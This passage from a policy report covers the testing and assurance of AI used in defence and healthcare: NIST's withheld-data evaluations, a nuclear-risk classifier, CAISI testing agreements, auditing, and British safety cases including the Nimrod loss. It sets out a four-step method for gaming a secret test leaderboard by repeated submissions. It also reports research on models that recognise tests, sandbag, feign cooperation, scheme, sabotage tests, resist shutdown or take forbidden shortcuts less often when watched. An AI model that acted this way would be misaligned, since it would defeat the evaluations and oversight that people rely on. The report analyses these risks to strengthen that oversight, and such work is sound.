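The clause on vendors followed a dispute with Anthropic. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted to rewrite a July 2025 contract to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and to remove terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation that requires contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. The president ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

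American forces kept using Claude in Iran anyway, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. This shows how dependent the department had become on one supplier.

The government argues that elected officials, Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do, just as a contractor that sells trucks does not choose where the Army drives them. It also argues that no commander can depend on a tool that its maker might withdraw in the middle of a campaign. This second argument is especially strong, because losing a targeting system without warning could lead to deaths even if the company had good reasons for withdrawing it.

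One argument for the company's limits is that a use can be legal even if the model is bad at it. American policy allows some fully autonomous weapons after review, so "any lawful use" could include jobs for which nobody has tested Claude. In healthcare, makers of medical devices must say what their products are for, and evidence for one purpose does not automatically cover another. This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the one on domestic surveillance, which is mainly about protecting civil liberties that a model could threaten even if it were excellent at surveillance.

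The two sides were partly arguing about separate powers. A contract could prevent a vendor from switching off a model and also bar the department from using it for a new purpose until independent testers had approved it. If the vendor does not state the acceptable uses, the department has to do so itself and test each one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum makes assurance a term of the contract but leaves open whether the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to set limits.

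On May 1, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This should make it easier to replace a vendor that withdraws or whose model proves faulty. It also creates more work for testers, because a good result for Claude on target files does not carry over to a model from OpenAI or Google.

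The policy now favors the government's position for every vendor. Memorandum 11 directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it permits exceptions of up to a year. CSIS reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's legal challenge had produced mixed results. It was then unclear which of the other companies' models would run on Maven.

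### An oversight office with three of its ten posts filled

In 2022, the Pentagon assigned an office to oversee its responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions, according to an October audit by the Government Accountability Office described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The count dates from the month the war began, before the expansion to eight vendors.

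A staffing figure does not measure the quality of the work, and other parts of the department also test AI. But the independent weapons test office, which might have filled some of the gap, has lost most of its civilian staff.

The work would be demanding even for a full team. If three reviewers each checked 100 summaries a day for the 20 working days in a month, they could check 6,000, or 750 for each of eight vendors' models. If they found no dangerous omissions in 750 summaries, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 250. Ten reviewers who also found none could lower that limit to about one in 800. Across 13,000 target files, a rate of one in 800 would mean about 16 summaries with dangerous omissions.

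In August 2025, the department's AI office, the CDAO, also began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the move as "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led a predecessor of the office, argued that it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that it would bring research and fielding closer together. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, says the change has let the office work much faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

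Mapes may well be right about speed, since AI has not become a low priority. But the move creates a different problem for assurance, because the under secretary who supervises the office that fields AI also runs the board that can waive tests. That official should not be the only judge of whether a test is an obstacle.

### What testers can learn in 30 days

The argument for speed begins with the amount of information the military collects. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analyzing it. Soldiers can die if nobody watches the footage that shows a missile launcher, just as they can if a model makes a mistake.

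This is a good argument for using AI, but a weaker one for replacing a working model within a month. The benefit of the 30-day target is only the difference between the new model and the old one. If the old model omits something important from 2% of summaries and the new one from 1%, then a month's delay means 100 more summaries with omissions for every 10,000 produced that month. The delay would be worthwhile if testing during that month uncovered a new fault in, say, 3% of summaries. The department can't know which situation it is in without testing the new model.

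The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That may be true of a tool that drafts travel orders, because someone can correct an error the next day. The strategy gives no evidence that it is true of a tool that ranks targets, yet it applies the same 30 days to both.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that such a short evaluation doesn't establish where a model fails. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These figures are a poor guide to Maven, because the models are now old and answering from memory differs from answering questions about a supplied file. The broader point still holds, because only a test on target files can show how well a model handles them.

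They also predict that operators will learn to distrust and bypass a model whose failures nobody has mapped. Maven's experience so far gives more reason to worry that operators will trust the model too much. Stanley reports a fourfold increase in users, and the earlier experiments on automation bias suggest that people often accept confident machine advice even when it is wrong. Training could help, but teaching people takes longer than installing a model. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, has more than 1.2 million users, but just over 30,000 people have received its training, or about one for every 40 users. According to Stanley, its AI agents already give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict.

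A month is long enough for some useful tests. On the first night, an automated test could run the new model on thousands of old target files with known answers. For the next few weeks, the model could work in shadow deployment, summarizing live files while officers saw only the old model's summaries. Reviewers would concentrate on the files where the two summaries differed. If that happened in 2% of 10,000 files, even three people could review all 200. They would also need to check a random sample of the other 9,800 to look for mistakes that both models made.

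A month is too short to find out how tired officers use the new model in a realistic exercise, or to see many examples of a rare failure. The department could meet its target by releasing the model for translation and routine paperwork after 30 days and keeping the old model for target files until the longer tests are finished. The strategy already requires systems with interchangeable parts, which should make it fairly easy to run two models side by side and return to the old one if the new one fails.

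The department's strategy called for initial demonstrations of seven leading AI projects by July. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed that date and had made no statement about the projects' status.

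## Government tests on withheld and classified material

An evaluation can be private and still independent. In school exams, for example, the examiners keep the questions secret until exam day, mark the papers themselves and then release the grades. A government laboratory can test AI the same way if developers never see its questions. But governments also have to withhold the results of some tests because the results could help an enemy, and outsiders then have much less reason to trust those tests.

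### NIST's tests on withheld data

In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests volunteered models in a sealed environment. Organizations can take part as data providers, which supply a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, or as model providers, which supply a model. A hospital, for instance, could provide 5,000 unpublished scans and learn how leading models read them, without running the test itself or showing the scans to the models' makers.

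NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material. A military unit with classified recordings of enemy drones would therefore need another testing site.

The first three tests all use images. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, one has 641 trials on quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons, and another has 3,000 on recognizing public safety emergencies. The third has 10,000 trials and is the most relevant to medicine. In the test's specification, NIST (2026) explains that each image shows DNA sequencing data for a small region of the genome, and the accompanying text lists genetic variants supposedly found there. The model has to decide whether the whole list is right. The answer key combines results from several sequencing technologies, and experts have confirmed it.

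The score is the average of two error rates, so lower is better:

(miss rate + false alarm rate) ÷ 2

A miss is when the model accepts a list containing an error, and a false alarm is when it rejects a correct list. Suppose 8,000 lists are correct and 2,000 contain an error. A model that accepts everything would be right 80% of the time but miss every bad list. Its score would be (1 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The formula weights both mistakes equally, but a clinic might not, because a false alarm wastes an expert's time while a miss could contribute to a wrong diagnosis.

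NIST publishes results for every submitted model, with the submitter's name and a measure of uncertainty. A company therefore can't submit five models and reveal only the best score, though it can choose not to submit any if it expects them to do badly.

The program is still new. NIST scheduled testing to start in August, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, and at launch it had results for only one model, listed as "Example Model 1." The agency hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually, but warns that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new data.

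### How withheld questions can leak

Withholding the test images prevents contamination because a model cannot memorize images that its developer never had. The data provider never publishes them, so they don't reach the websites from which developers collect training data. NIST runs the model on the images and gives the developer only a score.

Testing a model on withheld images works only if the data provider kept them private and the model runs somewhere its developer can't record the questions. If testers sent the images to the developer's own servers, the developer could save them for training.

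Even a score reveals a little information about the test. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a test of 3,000 questions, and every version would answer 90% of such questions correctly in the long run. If their mistakes are independent, luck alone will typically move each score by about half a percentage point, and the best of the 20 will probably score about 91%. The extra point would disappear on new questions, so a developer that releases this version and advertises its score would be overstating the model's accuracy.

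A cheat could go further without knowing anything about genomics:

1. Submit a program that ignores what each image shows and turns the image's data into a yes or no by an arbitrary fixed rule.
2. Look at the score. By chance, it will be slightly better or slightly worse than guessing.
3. Keep the rule if it did better than guessing, and reverse its answers if it did worse.
4. Repeat with many other rules, then submit a final program that lets all of them vote.

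On 10,000 yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, a cheat who had seen none of the questions would get about 53% right by taking a vote among 100 such rules, about 60% with 1,000 rules, and about 79% with 10,000.

Testers would notice 1,000 submissions from one company, and NIST tests models only as its capacity allows. But honest developers can cause the same problem on a smaller scale by keeping changes that raise their score and dropping those that lower it. A test agency can limit the number of entries, round the published scores or regularly replace the questions. It could also hold back a second set of questions and test each model on it only once. Keeping scores secret would stop the leak too, but buyers would have no scores to compare.

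### Nuclear questions that the developer may not see

For some subjects, writing the test requires secret knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details matter, and the government classifies many of them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has staff who know these details. Anthropic runs the model and serves its users but has no such staff.

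Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in 2024, when the NNSA started testing Claude for nuclear risks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that they had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into dangerous and harmless ones. It should flag a question about how to shape a bomb's core but allow a student's question about how a reactor works.

The NNSA could not hand over weapons secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. The NNSA instead provided a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to write artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and the NNSA helped check the results. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

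How serious it is to miss one dangerous prompt in 20 depends on whether the misses are independent. They probably aren't, because a person who finds wording that works can keep using it. If they were, someone who asked three dangerous questions would escape notice on all three only about once in 7,000 cases.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence. If the test contained 100 harmless prompts, for example, a perfect result would still be compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to 3%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 30,000 false alarms. Once the classifier was running on real conversations, Anthropic found that it had flagged discussions of news from the Middle East, which a further check showed to be harmless.

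This arrangement was less independent than NIST's program. The NNSA supplied the expertise, but Anthropic wrote the prompts, helped build the classifier and published the results. The NNSA could test the classifier more rigorously by writing several hundred prompts that Anthropic never sees and reporting only the score.

### Agreements for testing before release

The government now has wider arrangements for such work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. These agreements let the government test models before and after release,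 including in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, which lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would hide. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still contain a great deal of information about them, which someone could extract by stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards.

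CAISI can draw on testers from across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department laboratories among the taskforce's first members. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security as well as conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

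The three arrangements differ in who gets to see what.

| | Who sees the questions | Who tests the model | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITE | NIST and the data provider | NIST | Everyone |
| Nuclear classifier | Anthropic and the NNSA | Anthropic, with the NNSA's help | Anthropic and the NNSA; the public has the headline figures |
| CAISI agreements | Government testers | Government testers, often with safeguards removed | The government and, through its feedback, the developer |

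NIST's May announcement gives the number of CAISI's evaluations but none of their scores. Like the 800 findings from the Pentagon's medical chatbot pilot, that number measures activity and does not show how safe any model is.

The tests are also too narrow for a hospital or a military headquarters, because they focus on national security, particularly on what a model might help an attacker do. A model with no useful knowledge of nuclear weapons may still omit a penicillin allergy from a patient's summary, or miss the note that a target is now a school. A good result from CAISI should not replace tests of the product in the job it will do.

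Memorandum 11, the June 2026 order on AI in national security, might have helped with those tests. It set an October 3 deadline for standard test methods and called for a test range. By early December, the government had apparently not published the methods or announced the range, although it may have delivered either one privately.

NIST released its draft TEVV-Athlon framework in August, but nothing shows that it did so in response to the order. The framework's four-stage method, outlined in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), lets each organization design its own assessment, which could be very useful to a hospital with unusual patients. But if eight military units each design their own test, they may not be able to compare their scores, and allowing such comparisons is a large part of why standard methods exist.

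### Models that recognize a test

Hiding the questions prevents a model from memorizing them, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model might then mislead its testers. It could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would. Sandbagging would undermine a test for nuclear knowledge, because a model that hid its knowledge would appear safe. False cooperation would undermine a test of an assistant that will handle military files.

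The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published evidence on December 2, 2026. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

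The 96% figure does not mean that the model always concluded it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. A nurse who suspects an alarm is a drill may still respond properly.

Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine records of its own automated tests. The tools linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 records, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a buyer can't tell whether to adjust the safety results slightly or disregard them.

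In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the researcher added one sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, so the numbers are not a general estimate of how much models cheat outside tests.

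Still, running more tests would not reveal a gap of that size. Suppose an assistant broke a rule in 7% of tests and 34% of real tasks. Running 3,000 tests would give a very precise estimate of 7%, but officers would face a rate almost five times as high. The earlier calculation that 299 clean trials are good evidence of a failure rate below one in 100 has the same weakness, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work.

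A model can recognize a classified test scenario as easily as a public one if the scenario is too tidy or offers an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. A shadow deployment on a classified network would be harder to recognize as a test because it would use officers' actual requests, with their typing errors and irrelevant details. This method works better for a model that writes summaries than for an agent that sends messages or changes files, because the agent may notice that its actions have no effect.

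### What this means for national security use

Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, argues in its memo *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) that government testers should plan for the possibility that they have missed something. The memo's main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its true aims or abilities. Because failing to find scheming does not prove there is none, Apollo wants agencies to test the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself.

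For example, testers could instruct a model to try to copy a secret file out of a military system, then count how often the monitoring software stops it. If the software stops 995 of 1,000 varied attempts, the agency has some protection even if it misjudged the model. The test would be less informative if the instructed model tried less cleverly than one that was actually scheming.

Apollo also recommends moving gradually from unclassified, low-stakes work to more sensitive uses, and returning to controlled testing if worrying behavior appears. Agencies should decide in advance what results they expect, and contracts for prototypes should set acceptable failure rates. Utah's prescription pilot had similar stages, but its original agreement set no passing scores.

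Apollo's concern is based partly on experiments in which models sabotaged tests or tried to avoid being shut down. The settings were artificial, and it is unknown how often a model would do these things in a government office. The advice is sensible even for an agency that thinks scheming is unlikely, because limiting which files an assistant can delete also protects against accidental deletions.

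In a later report, Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognize tests may appear harmless during evaluation but act differently in use. Apollo wants evaluators to be able to examine the model's internal workings. It would benefit from rules requiring more of this kind of testing, but the argument holds for any evaluator who can see only a model's answers.

### How outsiders could check a secret result

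The strongest objection to secret testing is that the public cannot find the tester's mistakes. If a classified test had an error in its answer key, only people with clearance could notice it, and they might work for the department that wants to deploy the model quickly.

One proposed remedy is to let independent auditors see confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do for company finances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance but describes the top two as infeasible for now. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company's practices more broadly. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

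They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want governments to write especially strong audit requirements into contracts for health and defense. For classified tests, the auditors would need security clearances as well as technical skill, and few people have both.

An auditor can also be too close to the company. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. To reduce this pressure, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A government tester does not depend on the developer's fees, but it may depend on officials who have already promised to deploy the model.

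Repeating a test can be difficult even for someone with full permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that the person may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. An agency could make later checks easier by keeping a frozen copy of the tested model with the test records. The Forum also considers outside testers especially useful in classified subjects, where developers may lack the data or expertise.

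Published summaries would help people who will never have clearance. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's leaders and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic already publishes some reports this way. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it said it had removed text that might help people misuse the model or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The first reason is easy to defend, but the second requires more trust because a company might label its most embarrassing results commercially sensitive. Anthropic let an internal review team read the removed text, but an outside auditor could better confirm that the redactions were fair.

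A summary of a classified test could give the model version, the test date, the use the model was tested for, the number of trials and whether the model met a standard set in advance. An enemy would learn little from this, but a hospital or an allied army would learn much more than it does from a count of evaluations. The government might reasonably delay publishing a failure, since announcing that a model can help design a weapon would show attackers which one to use. That reason for delay would no longer apply once the developer had fixed the fault or withdrawn the model.

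Auditors also need different levels of access for different jobs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) distinguish four levels in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. The examples in the table are for an assistant used in a hospital or a military headquarters.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's inputs and outputs | Count how often its summaries omit an allergy |
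| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each answer | Look for a hidden phrase that makes the model behave differently |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis, but no copy of the model | Examine whether signs that the model suspects a test affect its answers |
| White-box | The complete model | Repeat the analysis without relying on the developer's systems |

If an app recommends insulin doses, comparing thousands of its answers with those of specialists is a good way to find out how often it is wrong. Tlaie and Farrell liken testing a model only from the outside to "asking a machine whether it is safe," which is too harsh for many uses like this one. Deeper access becomes more important when the evaluator has reason to think that the model behaves differently during tests or that someone has tampered with it.

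Deeper access also makes it easier to steal the model. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at a secure site but consider this infeasible at present. They suggest combining protected computing systems with legal agreements, because remote work exposes the model to hackers, including those employed by foreign states. In medicine, outsiders already examine confidential designs. The European Union requires external assessment of high-risk medical devices, which often includes a review of their algorithms and training data. The FDA's proposed confidential file on foundation models would give American reviewers some of the same information, but only if developers volunteered it.

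## Safety cases in British defence and the National Health Service

In Britain, the armed forces and the National Health Service (NHS) both ask for a written safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A test result, public or secret, does not show why the system is acceptable for that use.

### The parts of a safety case

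Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide a safety case into three elements in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. Evidence is what people have observed about the system. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about real use. Without an argument, a hospital can have many test results but no reason to think they apply to its own wards.

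*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a simulated copy of British airspace, also recommends stating the context of use and the assumptions behind the argument. A good case includes rebuttals, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. A hospital doctor checks and signs each draft. The safety case's main claim is that, on this hospital's adult medical wards, these summaries are no more dangerous than ones doctors write alone. Five smaller claims support it, and the evidence for each is invented for this example.

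| Supporting claim | Evidence | Can tests of the AI fill this part? |
|---|---|---|
| Few drafts contain a dangerous error | Pharmacists compare 1,500 drafts with the full records and find three | Yes, for similar patients and the same version |
| Doctors catch most of those errors | Doctors on normal shifts correct 170 of 200 planted errors | Only if the test includes doctors |
| The patients' records are accurate | Staff check a sample against what patients and pharmacies report | No |
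| Someone will notice if the AI gets worse | A named pharmacist reviews 50 summaries a month, and the vendor must announce updates | No, because this is a plan |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Clinicians and managers weigh it against the time saved | No, because this is a judgment |

The argument combines the first two results. The AI makes a dangerous error in 0.2% of drafts and doctors miss 15% of the planted errors, so about 0.03% of signed summaries should contain a dangerous error. If an audit finds such errors in 0.1% of the summaries that doctors write alone, the AI looks like an improvement, and it would still look like one if its real error rate were twice what the pharmacists found.

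But the argument assumes that doctors catch real errors as often as planted ones. A planted tenfold overdose is easier to notice than an omitted allergy, which leaves nothing on the screen. If doctors missed 60% of the real errors, 0.12% of signed summaries would be dangerous, and the main claim would be false. Checking another 10,000 drafts would not remove this doubt, because it would not show how often doctors catch real errors. The hospital would need a second trial, using omissions copied from real drafts.

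### What the Ministry of Defence requires

The British military's main rules for AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They cover systems from target recognition to language models for human resources, but not common office tools whose output carries little risk. Teams must analyze the safety risks the AI adds and include them in the safety case for the wider system, such as the drone that carries it, but they do not need a separate safety case for every AI model.

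Most of what teams must document would fit into that safety case. For software that recognizes vehicles in drone video, the team must define the intended operating conditions, perhaps daylight over open country. It must identify hazards, including those that faulty data could cause, and show that the software meets set performance targets. It must record where the data came from and keep separate sets for training, testing and independent verification. It must also show that the software behaves safely in foreseeable conditions outside its design, such as snow, and state who is accountable for its use.

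JSP 936 requires a level of confidence that matches the harm a failure could do. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it sets no maximum error rate. A team may argue that an AI is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces, as the hypothetical hospital does. If gaps in the assurance leave too much risk, the ministry must not adopt the AI.

Each use of AI also gets an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact and determines who must approve the project.

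| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defense, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organization concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The weakness is that teams rate the residual risk, the risk left when safeguards are "in place and working as intended." For example, the vehicle software might label an ambulance as a troop carrier. The team could rate this risk as critical without safeguards but moderate with an operator checking each label, and the Army could then approve the project itself. If operators accept nearly every label, the project will have avoided senior approval because of a safeguard that does not work. JSP 936 calls for special attention to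 AI used in weapons and to novel or contentious uses, but its wording seems to make referral to the central policy unit depend on the same rating. Teams should have to test a safeguard before using it to lower a risk rating.

### How far the ministry has got

The Ministry of Defence did not expect immediate compliance with JSP 936. A cover note describes it as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

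The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organizations, including the Royal Navy and the agency that runs oil pipelines, had each named a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers set up oversight and submit yearly statements backed by evidence, but they do not test or certify systems. More than half of the organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The report describes the work as being at a "formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge.

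This is the ministry's own account, and it omits the numbers of systems at each risk level, refusals and withdrawals, which would show whether JSP 936 had ever stopped a project. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence and arguments are adequate. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they see the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and skills.

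The ministry also has an incomplete view of its own AI use. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This may not breach JSP 936, which excludes low-risk office tools. But without central tracking, the ministry will struggle to check whether staff are judging "low risk" correctly.

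Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, want mandatory testing and more openness about implementation as the country spends over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. JSP 936 already formally requires testing, so the lack of openness seems to be the larger gap. *Supporting Resources*, an undated page accompanying a set of military ethics cards, says the directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public.

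### Two safety standards for hospital software

England's health service divides clinical risk management between the company that makes a system and the organization that uses it. The standard DCB0129 applies to makers, and DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other users. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*.

The maker and the hospital must each assess the risks separately, because each knows things the other does not. The maker of the discharge tool may know that it handles long records badly, but only the hospital knows that one doctor signs 30 summaries in an hour on Friday afternoons.

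DCB0129 also requires a maker to keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This officer is a clinician who takes responsibility for the safety work, so that someone who understands patients judges how a software fault could harm them. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes an assessment in which suppliers submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. NHS England's safety group reviews these before authorizing release.

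The hazard log lists what could go wrong and what the maker or hospital has done about it. One entry for the discharge tool might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary omits that the hospital stopped a patient's blood thinner |
| Possible harm | The family doctor renews it, and the patient bleeds |
| Initial risk | High |
| Controls | The tool lists every change of medicine separately, and the doctor must confirm each one |
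| Remaining risk | Medium, until a trial shows that doctors read the list |
| Responsible person | The ward pharmacist |

A legal duty doesn't guarantee that people carry it out well or consistently. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports wide disagreement over what "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" mean in NHS England's template. Safehand sells training in the standards, so it benefits from confusion, but the problem is plausible. If one company rates the blood-thinner hazard before counting the doctor's check and another rates it afterwards, the same hazard will look high in one log and low in the other. A hospital comparing the two logs could choose the more dangerous product.

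The standards apply to health IT systems in general, which would include AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the record. The rules need updating because the vendor of such a tool may change the underlying model every few weeks, while the hospital's safety case still describes the version it bought.

NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024, partly because of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). The trade publication HTN reports that another reason was the move from long development projects to short cycles of building and testing. Officials held 11 focus groups in 2025. A public consultation from June 29 to September 11, 2026 asked whether to adopt other risk standards instead. Even if the standards were replaced, someone would still need to reopen the safety case after each important update.

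### The American claims-based framework

Kapusta and colleagues, who include a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, have proposed a similar method for American defense. Their definition of assurance would be the main claim for every system. Developers would break that claim into smaller ones and build a case for them in three phases.

In the first phase, developers describe the system, write the claims, and agree on what evidence would support them and who will review it. In the second, they test the system, fix problems and test again until the relevant people accept the case. In the third, they monitor the system in service and keep reassessing it, including whenever an unexpected risk appears.

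The framework's main practical attraction is that one test can serve several reviewers. For example, testing whether a false sensor signal makes a robot swerve gives evidence about both security and safety, so two offices do not need to order separate tests. Agreeing on the evidence beforehand also makes it harder for a developer to lower the standard after a bad result.

However, the framework doesn't set acceptable risk levels or assign roles, and Kapusta and colleagues accept that it needs more detail for practical use. Reviewing the cases would also take many people. The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, while its responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts. With one safety case per use, each of those three people would have 126 to review.

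### The Nimrod disaster

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refueling. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's makers had completed its safety case the year before.

*The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had been the best chance to prevent the accident, and that this chance was missed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a ministry team drew up the safety case, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

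In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the ministry accepted the safety case during a PowerPoint session. At that point 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were not properly closed or mitigated. Nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

According to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The aircraft's record was less reassuring than it looked, because it included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal. A high benchmark score, or a year without reported harm, could similarly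 encourage people to assume that an AI system is safe.

The Nimrod's dangerous design, with its hot pipes, was decades older than the safety case, so the case did not cause the fire. But the finished case gave people a reason to stop looking for the danger. Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases in general had become "positively dangerous" because they created false confidence. His criticisms included excessive length, obscure language, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and audits that examined the process rather than the substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already found similar faults in railway safety cases.

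These criticisms may matter more now that a language model can produce 200 polished pages in minutes, which makes the length of a safety case even poorer evidence of careful thought than it was in 2005.

### Independent challenge, recorded doubts and revision

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he did not want to abolish them. He recommended shorter "risk cases," written inside the armed forces with a major role for those who fly and repair the aircraft. He meant the new name to direct attention to managing risks rather than assuming safety. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government responded by setting up a military aviation authority.

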